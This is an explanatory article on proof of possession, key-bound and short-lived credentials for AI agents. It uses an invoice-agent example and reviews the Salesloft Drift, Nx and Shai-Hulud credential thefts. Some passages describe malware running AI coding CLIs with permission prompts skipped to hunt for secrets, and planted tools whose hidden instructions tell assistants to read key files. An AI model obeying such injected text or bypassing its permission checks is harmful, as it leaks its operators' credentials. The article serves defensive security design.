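# Proof of possession and short-lived credentials for AI agents

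## What is an agent's credential, and why is a copied one dangerous?

Proof of possession is a way for a program to show that it controls a secret key without revealing the key. Engineers often pair it with credentials that expire soon after issue, so that a copied credential either does not work or soon stops working. An AI agent is software that repeatedly consults a language model and acts through tools and services. Both measures predate agents, but they have become pressing for agents because an agent has to log in to nearly everything it uses, and its secrets usually work for anyone who holds them.

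A credential is data that a program presents to get access to a service. For example, a company might run an agent that reads invoices that arrive by email, compares them with orders, and calls a payments service to pay the ones that match. The company's login server is the issuer, which signs the credential and gives it to the agent. The payments service is the relying party, which receives the credential and decides whether to accept it. The language model is only one part of the agent and doesn't need to see the credential, although in many set-ups it can.

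### Keys, tokens and certificates

The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that the payments service generates once and that someone at the company pastes into the agent's settings. The agent sends the string with every request and the service looks it up in its records, so the service is both issuer and relying party. Such keys often have no expiry date. Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo write in *Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, that the keys also tend to give access to a whole service rather than one function, and that people leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

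OAuth is a standard that lets a user or company grant a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. The issuer gives the agent an access token, which normally carries a set of permissions and an expiry time, and the agent sends this token to the payments service. Many issuers also provide a refresh token, which the agent sends only to the issuer to get a new access token when the old one expires. A program that runs on a server usually has to send its own secret along with the refresh token. A refresh token is often more useful to a thief than an access token because it may last for months, while an access token may last an hour.

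To use a key pair, the agent generates a private key, essentially a large secret number, and computes a public key from it. Anyone may see the public key, and the scheme's security depends on how hard it is to derive the private key from it. The agent uses the private key to compute a digital signature over a message. The signature is a short value that depends on the key and on every character of the message. A service that has the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but it can't use either the public key or the signature to sign anything else as the agent.

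A certificate ties a public key to a name. For example, it might state that a certain public key belongs to the company's invoice agent until Friday. A certificate authority, which is one type of issuer, signs the certificate, and the payments service checks the signature with the authority's public key, which it already has. The agent can show the certificate to anyone because it contains no secret.

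Many modern tokens are JSON Web Tokens, or JWTs. Jones (2015), in *JSON Web Token (JWT)*, defines one as a string that represents a set of claims in JSON, a plain-text format for data. A signed JWT has three parts with dots between them. The header gives the signature algorithm, the payload holds the claims, and the signature comes last. For the invoice agent the payload might look like this:

```
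{ "iss": "company-login",
  "sub": "invoice-agent",
  "aud": "payments-service",
  "exp": 1796464800 }
```

The fields give the issuer, the subject, the intended audience and the expiry time. The expiry time is written in seconds since the start of 1970, and here it is 10:00 UTC on 5 December 2026. The signature covers both header and payload, so a thief can't change the expiry time without invalidating the token. The signature shows that the login server made this token and that nobody has altered it since, but not who is sending it now.

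### What a thief can do with a copy

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use without proving that they hold a cryptographic key. OAuth access tokens are bearer tokens by default, and API keys behave like them. A key-bound token, by contrast, identifies a public key, and the relying party should accept the token only with proof, usually a fresh signature, that the sender holds the matching private key.

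| What the thief has copied | What the copy allows |
|---|---|
| API key | Requests from any machine, until someone revokes the key |
| Bearer access token | Requests from any machine within the token's permissions, until it expires |
| Bearer refresh token | A supply of new access tokens from the issuer, if the thief also has any secret the issuer asks for |
| Certificate alone | Nothing |
| Key-bound token alone | Nothing, at a relying party that checks the proof |
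| Key-bound token and its private key | The same as a bearer access token |

Malicious code on the agent's own machine can often misuse a credential without copying it, either by sending requests from that machine or by using the key there to sign data. And if the payments service never checks the proof of possession, a key-bound token works like a bearer token, so anyone who copies it can use it.

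The exposure window is the time during which a stolen credential, with or without its key, still works. A short lifetime shortens the window, while key binding is meant to prevent it altogether. How much either would help depends on where the thief operates from and how fast the thief acts, and three large thefts since the summer of 2025 differ in both respects.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

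Drift is an AI chat agent from the sales software company Salesloft. It held OAuth tokens that let it connect to its customers' other systems, including their customer databases at Salesforce. According to the company's statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, intruders got into Salesloft's GitHub account sometime between March and June 2025. From there they reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the tokens.

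*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, describes how the thieves exported large volumes of data from numerous companies' Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as Amazon cloud keys, passwords and access tokens for the data platform Snowflake. They also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on 20 August. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

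The thieves copied tokens from storage and used them elsewhere, without tricking the chat agent's model. The network addresses that Larsen and colleagues list belong to rented cloud servers and to exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Key binding is designed for this situation. If Salesforce had required a fresh signature with each request, from a key that Drift kept in hardware or in a separate signing service, the tokens would have been useless on those servers. But if the private key had been in a file beside the tokens, the thieves would have copied it too. Intruders inside Drift's cloud environment might also have managed to get signatures there for a while.

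Short-lived access tokens alone would have done little, because the thieves had refresh tokens too. Limiting the refresh tokens to a day or so would have shortened the campaign, but every customer would have had to reconnect Drift repeatedly.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx is a tool for building software, with about six million installs a week. Its makers distribute it through npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers download packages. The attackers first stole the team's npm token, the credential for publishing there, as Strumpflohner describes in *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account. They opened a pull request, a proposed change to the code, with shell commands in its title. An automated workflow that checked titles ran the commands, which gave the attackers a GitHub token with write access. They used that token to start the publishing workflow on a branch containing their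 own script, which sent them the npm token.

On 26 August 2025 they used it to publish altered versions of Nx, which stayed on the registry for four hours. On each computer that installed one, a script searched for secrets such as tokens, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. GitGuardian (2025), a company that looks for leaked secrets in public code, found 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories, most commonly credentials for GitHub, npm, Amazon's cloud and OpenAI. GitGuardian counts each repository as one compromised machine, but the real number of machines is probably a little lower, since the security company Wiz found that some victims had run the package several times and had several repositories.

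Half of the secrets still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* shows how long stolen tokens can stay valid when revoking them depends on people noticing the theft. Almost 90% of the stolen GitHub tokens were valid on the morning of 28 August, more than a day after GitHub had taken the repositories down, and almost 80% were still valid on the evening of the 29th. GitHub then revoked them in bulk, and the share fell to about 5%. By then, the attackers had used live tokens to make victims' private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these repositories, while Wiz counted over 6,700, from at least 480 accounts.

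Limiting the tokens' lifetime to a few hours would have prevented most of this second round, because tokens stolen in the first hours would have expired by 28 August, when it began. Key binding would have prevented it too, provided the script could not read the private keys (it was also collecting private keys from disk). Neither would have stopped the first upload, because the script ran on the developer's own machine and used GitHub's command-line tool, which was already logged in.

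The answer is less clear for the publishing token. The Nx team replaced npm tokens with npm's trusted publishing, which gives the build system a new credential for each release, valid only for that release. But an attacker who can start the publishing workflow can also get a new credential from it. The team also began requiring manual approval with a second authentication factor before each release, which probably does more to stop such an attacker.

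### Shai-Hulud, September 2025 onwards

Less than three weeks after the Nx theft, a worm called Shai-Hulud automated the same kind of theft. A worm is a program that spreads by itself, and this one spreads through npm packages. Once it runs on a developer's machine or a build server, it gathers credentials. If it finds an npm token, it gets a list from the registry of every package the token may publish, downloads each one, inserts itself and publishes a new version. The worm then runs on the machine of anyone who installs that version. GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the worm on 14 September 2025 and removed more than 500 packages, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

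The Shai-Hulud worm kept coming back. In November 2025 it compromised 796 npm packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads in total, according to Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025), and CyberScoop reported more than 26,000 exposed GitHub repositories in under 24 hours. On 19 May 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recorded 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. By then the worm's source code was public, and copies multiplied. Cross (2026), in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm*, reports that one of the latest appeared on 8 October 2026 in a package called tensorlake. The worm and its copies steal npm and GitHub tokens, SSH keys, cloud credentials and, since April 2026, the configuration files of AI tools such as Claude.

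In most waves, the worm publishes from the infected machine with a token it finds there. Key binding does not stop this if the machine signs whatever a local program asks it to sign. Key binding would, however, have made exported copies useless, and the attackers relied on those too. Unit 42 found that the April 2026 versions collected stolen GitHub tokens from public commit messages and used them to spread. Shorter token lifetimes would have left fewer working tokens for the worm to find, and GitHub took this approach. In September 2025 it announced a seven-day limit for npm's granular tokens and urged projects to adopt trusted publishing. In 2026 it called removing long-lived credentials from build systems the "number one thing" a project can do against such attacks.

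The TanStack libraries had already adopted trusted publishing when the worm reached them on 11 May 2026. According to Unit 42's reconstruction, a pull request from the day before let the attackers plant altered files in a cache shared by TanStack's workflows. Eight hours after the files were planted, a maintainer merged an ordinary change, and the release workflow started and loaded them. The attackers' code then read the build process's memory, extracted the short-lived identity token that npm would accept, and sent it directly to npm. The workflow never reached its own publishing step because its tests had failed. The attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to TanStack's postmortem, as summarized in InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026).

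The short lifetime did not help here, because the attackers used the token immediately. Key binding would probably not have helped much either. The failure was that the attackers could run code inside the build job that had the right to publish, and that code could most likely have obtained a valid signature as easily as it obtained the token.

The same wave also made it dangerous to follow the usual advice and revoke a stolen token first. On infected machines, the worm left a background program that tried the stolen GitHub token every 60 seconds for a day and deleted the user's home directory if GitHub rejected the token.

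### Why agents add to the risk

Most of the stolen credentials belonged to developers and build systems, and this kind of theft doesn't require AI. Agents make it more likely and its consequences harder to contain.

An agent reads text from strangers as part of its job, and any text it reads may act as a command. The invoice agent opens whatever arrives in the mailbox, and an invoice can contain instructions for the model. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists this first among the properties that make ordinary secrets riskier for an agent to hold than for a developer. Attackers have begun to exploit it to find credentials. *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a worm that planted fake tools in coding assistants, with hidden instructions to read the user's key files.

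The Nx malware had used a cruder method in 2025. It looked for the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q, started them with options that skip permission prompts, and asked them to list interesting files. The malware's plain search script caused most of the damage. Wiz found that the AI tools yielded data in under a quarter of cases, and that the roughly 20,000 files taken this way contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets. Some tools were not set up properly, some searched only Nx's own folder, and almost a quarter of the attempts with Claude ended in a refusal.

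Agents also start other programs. An agent may launch a converter to read a PDF invoice, or install a package to complete a coding task. On npm, installing a package has meant running its install script. These subprocesses normally run with the agent's own rights and can read the same files and settings, including an API key. Ganesan points out that the agent's own safeguards do not observe what its subprocesses do. A converter could therefore read the key from disk even if the model would never reveal it.

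Keys can also be copied without any theft. If the company needs ten invoice agents at the end of the month, it starts ten copies from one template, and each copy gets any key stored in the template. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that software alone cannot guarantee that only one instance of an agent exists, and that many organizations run their agents on shared API keys. When all ten agents present the same key, the payments service cannot distinguish them from each other or from an eleventh that a thief has set up. Revoking the key stops all of them. A similar problem arises when an employee lends an agent a personal login, because the records then show the employee paying the bill, regardless of who sent the request.

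Finally, nobody watches each step an agent takes. An agent may make hundreds of calls in the middle of the night as part of normal work, so a thief's calls with the same token probably stand out less than they would on a person's account. The absence of a person also rules out passkeys, which people now use in place of passwords. A passkey uses a key pair in a phone or laptop and resists copying well, but as Ganesan notes, it requires a human gesture, such as a fingerprint, each time. The invoice agent has to prove that it holds its key without anyone present.

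## How can an issuer check that an agent holds a private key it never sees?

The invoice agent can prove that it holds a private key by signing a fresh message for the issuer, which checks the signature with the agent's public key. The private key stays with the agent, and no human has to be present. A valid signature shows that the applicant controls the key, but the issuer needs separate evidence of who the applicant is.

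### Issuance step by step

Suppose the invoice agent has just started on a new server and needs a credential for the payments service.

1. The agent generates a key pair and keeps the private key.
2. It sends the public key to the company's login server, the issuer.
3. The issuer replies with a challenge, a random value that nobody could have predicted.
4. The agent writes a short message with the challenge, its public key, the issuer's name, the time and the details of its request. It signs the message with the private key.
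5. The agent sends the signed message, along with evidence of its identity, such as a one-time code from an administrator.
6. The issuer verifies the signature with the public key and checks the other fields and the evidence. If everything is in order, it issues a credential that names the key and soon expires.

Jones, Bradley and Tschofenig (2016), in *Proof-of-Possession Key Semantics for JSON Web Tokens (JWTs)*, describe the same arrangement for tokens, in which the program that will present the token generates the key pair and the issuer receives only the public key. Clawdentity's *Identity Model* describes an identity service for agents that works this way. The agent generates its key on its own machine and registers the public key by answering a challenge. The service then signs a token that names the agent, its human owner and the key.

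If a company starts ten invoice agents from one template, each copy can generate its own key, so the payments service can tell them apart.

Each field in the signed message closes a particular gap:

| Signed field | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Challenge | Someone could replay an old proof, and the issuer couldn't tell whether the agent still controls the key |
| Public key | Someone could construct a different key that fits the same signature |
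| Issuer's name | A dishonest issuer could forward the proof and register the agent's key with another issuer |
| Time | An issuer that sends no challenges would accept a proof of any age |
| Name and permissions requested | Someone could change them on the way to the issuer |
| Label for the type of message | Someone could pass off a signature made for another purpose as a proof |

The label also protects the agent from a dishonest issuer, which could send a payment order in place of a random challenge. An agent that signed whatever it received would then authorize the payment. For this reason, Stiglic (2004) argued in *dual-use digital signature vulnerability* that the signed content should be readable and clearly usable only to prove possession.

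### A proof in small numbers

A program can prove that it knows a number without revealing it. The Schnorr proof, which underlies several modern signature schemes, shows how to do this using only multiplication and remainders.

The agent and the issuer first agree on three public numbers, p = 23, q = 11 and g = 2. They multiply modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The powers of 2 repeat every eleven steps because 2¹¹ = 2048 leaves a remainder of 1, so they can do arithmetic on exponents modulo 11.

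The agent's private key is x = 7. Its public key is y = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. Anyone could find the 7 here by trying all eleven exponents, but real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, or elliptic curves, where no practical search is known. The proof has four steps:

1. The agent picks a one-time secret, k = 3, and sends R = 2³ = 8.
2. The issuer sends a random challenge, c = 5.
3. The agent computes s = k + c·x = 3 + 35 = 38, which leaves 5 modulo 11, and sends s = 5.
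4. The issuer checks that gˢ equals R·yᶜ modulo 23. The left side is 2⁵ = 32, which leaves 9. On the right, 13⁵ leaves 4, and 8 × 4 = 32 also leaves 9.

The two sides are equal because s = k + c·x, so gˢ = gᵏ · (gˣ)ᶜ. The issuer can do the whole check with public numbers.

A cheat who doesn't know x has to send R before seeing the challenge c. The cheat can prepare an R that works for one guessed value of c, but that guess is right one time in eleven here and practically never with the much larger numbers used in practice. Anyone who could answer two different challenges with the same R could work out x.

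The same fact makes it dangerous for the agent to use a one-time secret twice. Suppose it uses k = 3 again and the challenge is now c = 2. It answers s = 3 + 14 = 17, which leaves 6. An eavesdropper who saw both runs knows that R was the same, and has two equations modulo 11:

```
5 = k + 5x
6 = k + 2x
```

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 3x = −1, which is the same as 3x = 10 modulo 11. The eavesdropper solves this to get the private key, x = 7, since 3 × 7 = 21 leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 11.

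An eavesdropper learns nothing comparable from a single run, or from many runs with a fresh k each time, because anyone can produce records that look just like the genuine ones. A faker picks the challenge and the answer first, say c = 4 and s = 10, and then solves for R. The left side of the check is 2¹⁰, which leaves 12, and 13⁴ leaves 18, so R must be 16, because 16 × 18 = 288 also leaves 12. The record (16, 4, 10) passes the check, and making it requires only the public key. If the faker picks c and s at random, each record is exactly as likely to appear as it is in genuine runs with a random challenge. A genuine record therefore can't help anyone find x any more than a record they made up themselves. The issuer is convinced only because it saw R before it chose c.

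Signatures remove the need for a live exchange. The agent computes c itself, as a hash of R and the message, so it can't choose R to suit a known c. The message includes the issuer's random challenge. Ed25519, the signature scheme Clawdentity uses, is a variant of this design. It derives k from the private key and the message, which avoids accidentally reusing k when a server's random number generator is faulty.

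### How existing protocols ask for the proof

The most common format for certificate requests, PKCS #10, dates from 1993 and includes no challenge. *PKCS #10* (Nystrom and Kaliski, 2000) defines a request as a name, a public key and optional attributes, which the applicant signs with the matching private key. The format leaves out the issuer's name and any validity period to keep requests short, partly because some certificate authorities accepted them on paper.

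Anyone who obtains a signed certificate request can send it to any certificate authority, even months later. The signature shows only that someone with the private key once signed the request, so the applicant may not have the key now. Malicious code that could use the agent's key for a minute could sign many requests under different names for later use. The request format has an optional challenge password attribute, but it is meant for requesting revocation. An issuer that wants evidence that a signature is recent has to get it from the protocol that carries the request.

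PKCS #10 also assumes that the key can sign, whereas some private keys can only decrypt. An agent might need one to receive confidential invoices, for example. Schaad (2005), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Certificate Request Message Format (CRMF)*, also known by its number, RFC 4211, covers both kinds. For a signing key, the applicant signs data that includes the public key and either a name or a value computed from a password that the issuer handed out earlier. For an encryption key, there are three methods:

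- **Decrypting a challenge.** The issuer encrypts a value with the public key. The applicant decrypts it and returns a hash of the result, preferably hashed together with its name.
- **Decrypting the certificate.** The issuer makes the certificate but sends it in encrypted form. Only the holder of the private key can read it, and the holder then confirms this to the issuer.
- **Sending the private key.** The applicant encrypts the private key itself for the issuer.

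The last method proves that the applicant has the key, but it also gives the key to the issuer. Schaad requires the encrypted package to include a name that identifies the applicant. Without that name, someone who intercepted a package meant for a key archive could build a certificate request around it and then ask the archive to recover the key.

Diffie-Hellman keys, which let two parties compute a shared secret, allow another approach. The applicant combines its private key with the issuer's public key to get the secret, then uses it to compute a check value over the request. The issuer computes the same secret from its own private key and the applicant's public key, and checks that it gets the same value. *Diffie-Hellman Proof-of-Possession Algorithms* (Schaad and Prafullchandra, 2013) describes how to put this value in the signature field of a PKCS #10 request. Unlike a signature, the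 value can't prove possession to a third party, because the issuer could have computed it alone. Newer kinds of key also need proofs of possession. *CMP* (2024), a draft from the IETF, the internet standards body, added them for key encapsulation keys, a type of encryption key common in designs meant to resist quantum computers.

*Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)* (Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues, 2019) describes the protocol Let's Encrypt uses to issue website certificates, which automates the whole exchange. The client signs its requests with an account key, and each signature covers the request's address and a one-time value from the server. To get the certificate, the client submits a PKCS #10 request signed with the private key that matches the public key in the certificate. The account signature shows that the request is new, which PKCS #10 alone can't show,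 but it is made with a different key from the one being certified.

The fullest set of checks is in the OpenID Foundation's *openid-4-verifiable-credential-issuance* (2025), a standard for loading digital credentials such as driving licences into phone wallets. A program can use the same kind of proof without a phone. For the invoice agent, the header and payload might look like this:

```
{ "typ": "openid4vci-proof+jwt",
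  "alg": "ES256",
  "jwk": { the agent's public key } }

{ "aud": "https://login.example.com",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "nonce": "q7Rk2vXw9LmT4sZb" }
```

The proof's header holds the type label, the signature algorithm and the public key, while the payload holds the issuer's name, the time and the challenge. The issuer has to check that the label is right, that the algorithm is an acceptable public-key signature algorithm, that the signature matches the key in the header, and that the header doesn't contain a private key. In this format a private key looks like a public key with extra fields, so a program could easily include it by mistake. The issuer also checks the challenge and the age of the proof.

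An attacker who replays such a proof gets only a duplicate credential for the same key and, as the OpenID Foundation points out, can't use it without the private key. The standard still recommends challenges, and requires them in the proof if the issuer has a service that provides them. The issuer can accept the same challenge more than once and decides how long to accept it. It can also put its own clock time in the challenge, so that the age check works even if the agent's clock is wrong. The standard also has an option in which the storage device vouches for the key (attestation) and the key itself signs nothing.

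| Mechanism | What the applicant signs | Fresh value from the issuer | Evidence of identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKCS #10 | Name, public key, attributes | None | Left to the issuer |
| RFC 4211, signing keys | Public key with a name or a password-based value | Left to the surrounding protocol | Password or earlier certificate |
| ACME | Requests with the account key, plus a PKCS #10 request with the certificate key | Yes, in each account-signed request | Control of the website's domain |
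| OpenID | Public key, issuer's name, time, challenge | Yes, if the issuer offers challenges | Access token |

### What goes wrong without the check

The most ordinary problem is that someone pastes the wrong public key into a request by mistake. The issuer then produces a credential the agent can't use, and the company finds out only when a payment fails.

A more serious problem is that anyone can submit someone else's public key, since it isn't secret. Suppose a thief registers the invoice agent's public key under the thief's own name. The thief still can't sign as the agent or decrypt its messages, but the key now has two certificates, and the agent's signatures verify against both.

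This makes it hard to settle disputes. If the agent signs a payment order, the thief can claim to have signed it, or the company can deny the order and blame the thief, since nobody can prove that the thief never had the key. Schaad considers this a reason to require the proof for any key whose signatures must serve as evidence later. The argument is weaker for keys that only log a program in, though Schaad still recommends the check for them wherever it is feasible.

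The thief can also collect replies meant for the agent. *Conclusions on Proof of Possession discussion* (2002), from the mobile standards body 3GPP, reproduces a Nokia paper that describes this attack. Suppose the invoice agent sends a supplier a signed and encrypted question about a bill. The thief intercepts the message and, though unable to read it, forwards it with the thief's own certificate attached. Because the signature matches that certificate, the supplier's software treats the thief as the sender and replies with an answer that may give away confidential details. Nystrom and Kaliski call this a "minor" ability because the attack fails if the signed text names its sender.

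With encryption keys, it can also be unclear whether a certificate holder is able to decrypt messages. Schaad gives the example of a university lecturer who wants to send an encrypted draft exam to the head of department and finds that several students have certificates for the head's public key. If the issuer checked that the students held the matching private key, the lecturer knows that they have it and can read the exam. Otherwise, the lecturer can't tell whether they stole the private key or only copied the public one.

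Rogue-key attacks are worse, because they let an attacker sign for somebody else. They affect schemes that merge several public keys into one. Suppose that large payments need a joint signature from the invoice agent and an approval agent, and that the payments service multiplies their public keys to get a joint key. With the small numbers from before, the invoice agent's public key is 13. An attacker who controls the approval agent waits to see this key, picks the secret 4, and computes 2⁴ = 16. The attacker then registers 3 as the approval agent's public key, because 13 × 3 = 39, which leaves 16 when divided by 23. The joint key is now 16, and the attacker knows its private key, 4. The attacker can therefore sign for both agents, and the payments service will accept the joint signature as valid.

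However, the attacker doesn't know the private key for the public key 3. It is 8, but with numbers of realistic size the attacker couldn't find it. An issuer that asks for proof of possession would therefore refuse to register the public key. Cryptographers have proved that simple proofs at registration are enough to secure several schemes of this kind, and some newer schemes avoid the problem by combining keys differently.

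### Can a later proof make the check redundant?

Nokia's paper argued that mobile networks should not require the proof. It dealt with planned certificates for phone subscribers, and one design used a signalling channel with very little capacity. A signature would take up much of that capacity, and a challenge would add an extra round trip. The paper also argued that a well-designed application would not need the check, because if every signed message names its sender, a thief with a second certificate for the same key gains nothing. Since a certificate doesn't record whether the issuer asked for proof, application designers have to assume it didn't.

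The check can also cause problems, because the key holder has to take part in it. In Nokia's example, someone gives a surprise gift by getting a certificate that lets the recipient's key spend money from the giver's account. An issuer that demands proof would have to involve the recipient and spoil the surprise. Similarly, a company might want to authorize an agent's key in advance, while the agent is switched off.

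The other participants in the 3GPP discussion agreed that the proof protects only against "sloppy application designers", but they disagreed about whether the standard should provide that protection. Marc Blommaert replied that nobody could review every application that would use the certificates, and that fraud would damage the reputation of the whole system. Stefan Schröder suggested that the issuer could refuse a public key already registered to someone else. That would take less work, but it works only within one issuer, and if a thief registers the key first, the issuer will refuse the real owner.

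Unlike Nokia, Schaad required every protocol that uses the CRMF format to enforce the proof in some way. Many applications then, including email protocols, did not check the link between sender and key themselves. Nokia's researchers also changed their recommendation in 2003. They still held that a well-designed application can do without the proof, but advised new certificate systems to require it because badly designed applications were already widely used and requiring it usually added little burden.

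Key-bound tokens are close to the case Nokia had in mind. The agent proves possession again with each request, so a thief who registers the agent's public key can't use the resulting token. Checking possession at issuance then mostly catches mistakes early and keeps the issuer's records reliable. The check is still necessary for joint signatures with merged keys, where an attacker who never had one of the private keys can pass the later check. An agent on an ordinary network can produce the proof in a fraction of a second, so there is little reason to leave it out unless someone deliberately wants to authorize an absent agent.

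### A valid signature that fitted two keys

In an early draft of the ACME protocol, a server could verify an applicant's signature correctly and still wrongly conclude that the applicant controlled a website. To get a certificate for the site, the applicant had to sign a small file with its account key and publish the signature in the site's DNS records, the public directory entries that only the site's administrator can edit. The server verified the signature with the applicant's account key, then checked that the same signature was in the DNS records. The designers wrongly assumed that a signature could belong to only one key and one message.

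Ayer (2015), in *Signature misuse vulnerability in draft-barnes-acme-04*, showed that in RSA, a widely used signature system, a signature can be valid under a key that did not produce it. An RSA public key consists of two numbers, n and e. A signature s is valid for a message, which RSA represents as a number m, if sᵉ leaves the remainder m after division by n. An attacker who can choose the key after the signature and message are fixed can set e = 1 and n = s − m. For example, if the victim's signature is 50 and the attacker's message is 8, then n = 42, and 50 divided by 42 leaves 8, so the victim's signature is valid for the attacker's message under the attacker's key.

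The attack on a website went as follows:

1. The attacker asked the server for a certificate for the victim's site and prepared the file to sign.
2. The attacker copied the victim's old signature from the DNS.
3. The attacker constructed a key under which that signature fitted the new file.
4. The attacker used ACME's account recovery process to replace the account key with the constructed one.
5. The server found that the signature was valid and that it matched the DNS record, and approved the request.

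The attacker never touched the victim's DNS records or private key. The attack needed a victim with an RSA account key whose signature was still in the DNS, an attacker's account with a recovery key, and server software that would accept such a strange key. Let's Encrypt's server was written in Go, whose RSA code did accept it, which is harmless in normal use. Ayer's later account, *Duplicate Signature Key Selection Attack in Let's Encrypt* (2015), adds that an attacker could also construct a key that any RSA software would accept, by choosing an n that makes the necessary calculation easy.

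Ayer reported the flaw on 11 August 2015, before browsers trusted Let's Encrypt's certificates. Let's Encrypt soon stopped applicants from changing account keys during a challenge, and in November it switched off the old challenges. In the new design, the applicant publishes a random token and a hash of its account's public key. Unlike a signature, this hash, called a key thumbprint, identifies the key, because nobody knows how to find a second key with the same hash.

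For proofs at issuance, the issuer can require the signed message to include the public key and check that this is the key about to be certified. Ayer's trick then fails, because the attacker has to fix the message before computing the key and so can't include the key in it.

### Evidence of who the applicant is

Anyone can generate a key pair, write "invoice-agent" in a request and sign it. The signature will be valid because the applicant controls the key. Nystrom and Kaliski therefore give the certificate authority two separate tasks, authenticating the applicant and verifying the signature.

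Different issuers rely on different evidence. A company can give each new agent a one-time code when it starts. ACME relies on control of the website's domain, but a powerful attacker can fake that control by forging the DNS replies the server receives. The cryptographer David Wong notes that Let's Encrypt has responded by fetching the applicant's evidence from several places on the internet instead of one.

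The evidence also has to be tied to the key. Suppose an attacker can alter traffic between the invoice agent and the login server. The agent sends its one-time code, its public key and a proof. The attacker keeps the code but replaces the other two with a different public key and a proof made with the matching private key. The proof is valid, and the issuer gives the attacker a credential in the agent's name.

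Schaad describes a defence in which the agent uses the code as a password to compute a check value over its public key, and never sends the code itself. The attacker doesn't know the code, so can't compute a check value for another key. The format repeats a hash to slow down guessing, but modern computers can do the minimum of 100 repetitions almost instantly, so the code should be long and random.

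In the OpenID standard, the agent shows that it is allowed to receive the credential by sending an access token, often a bearer token. Someone who steals a bearer token can generate a new key pair, make a valid proof with it, and receive a credential bound to that key. The OpenID Foundation therefore allows bearer tokens at this step only if they expire within about five minutes, and requires longer-lived access tokens to be bound to a key themselves.

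## Why should an issuer not hold agents' private keys?

An issuer that has a copy of the invoice agent's private key can sign payment orders as the agent. So can anyone who breaks into the issuer and takes the copy. The payments service can't tell these signatures from the agent's own, so nobody can show afterwards who sent an order. The issuer doesn't need the private key, because the agent can prove possession with a signature. Some agent services generate the key themselves anyway, probably because it saves the customer a step.

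### Who generates the key and who keeps it

With Clawdentity, the agent's private key is generated on the agent's machine and stays there in a file that other user accounts can't read. Someone who broke into the identity service would find only public keys. A valid signature therefore came from the agent or from someone who gained access to its machine.

If the issuer generates the key and keeps a copy, its staff can sign as the agent too. If an intruder steals the issuer's copies, they keep working after the issuer closes the breach, until every agent has a new key.

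Other issuers generate the key, deliver it once and promise to delete it. AgentValet's *Agent identity* describes a service that checks agents' requests before passing them on to other platforms. The service generates an RSA key pair for each new agent, keeps the public key and shows the customer the private key once. The company says it does not store the private key afterwards, but the customer has no way to check. Even if the company is honest, a copy could survive in a backup or a server log. The company also has to send the key to the customer, who then pastes it into a settings page or saves it to a file.

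AgentValet argues that giving each agent its own key solves the problem of attribution, because every entry in its log names one agent. But this doesn't settle a dispute between the customer and the service, because the service once had the private key, and it also checks the signatures and writes the log.

Elydora AgentAuth's *Documentation* describes two ways to create an agent's key pair. By default, the service's server generates the pair and returns the private key once, with a notice that the service doesn't store it. The customer can instead generate the pair locally and send only the public key, which the code examples recommend. Each credential has a `key_origin` field containing either "server_generated" or "client_provided". A website could use this field to refuse large payments from agents whose keys the issuer once had. However, the issuer fills in the field, so a dishonest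 issuer could enter a false value.

Finally, the operator (the company that runs the agent) can use a key service run by another company. The service keeps the private key and signs when the agent asks it to. But the agent has to log in to the service, and a thief who steals that login can ask for signatures too.

| Arrangement | Who can sign with the agent's key | What an intruder at the issuer gets | Who may have made a valid signature |
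|---|---|---|---|
| Agent generates the key | The agent, or a thief who copies the key from its machine | Public keys | The agent or that thief |
| Issuer generates the key and keeps a copy | The agent and the issuer | Every agent's private key | The agent, the issuer or a thief at either |
| Issuer generates the key, delivers it once and says it deletes it | The agent, and the issuer if a copy survives | Keys generated during the break-in, and any surviving copies | The agent, if the issuer really deleted the key and nobody copied it first |
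| Key service keeps the key | The key service, and anyone who can log in to it as the agent | Public keys, if the issuer is a different company | The agent, the key service or a thief with the agent's login |

Suppose an issuer registers 100 agents a day and an intruder controls its servers for the last day of the year. If the issuer generates the agents' private keys and keeps copies, the intruder gets all 36,500 keys from that year. If the issuer deletes each key after delivery, the intruder gets only the 100 keys generated that day. If the agents generate their own keys, the intruder gets none.

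### The rule for web certificates

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for website certificates in an industry body called the CA/Browser Forum. Its *Latest Baseline Requirements* forbid a certificate authority from generating the key pair for a customer's web server certificate, or from accepting a request that uses a key pair it generated earlier. Others may archive the customer's private key only with the customer's permission. If the authority learns that a private key has reached an unauthorized person, it must revoke every certificate that contains the matching public key.

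Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was the first to ban the practice. Its *Distributing Generated Private Keys in PKCS#12 Files* gives two reasons. Customers don't know who else has their key, and anyone who has it could forge their signatures or read their messages. The authority might also send the key over an insecure channel, such as unencrypted email. SwissSign, a certificate authority, told customers in *Changes to Key Generation Methods for SSL Certificates* that they would have to generate their own keys because of version 2.6 of Mozilla's policy.

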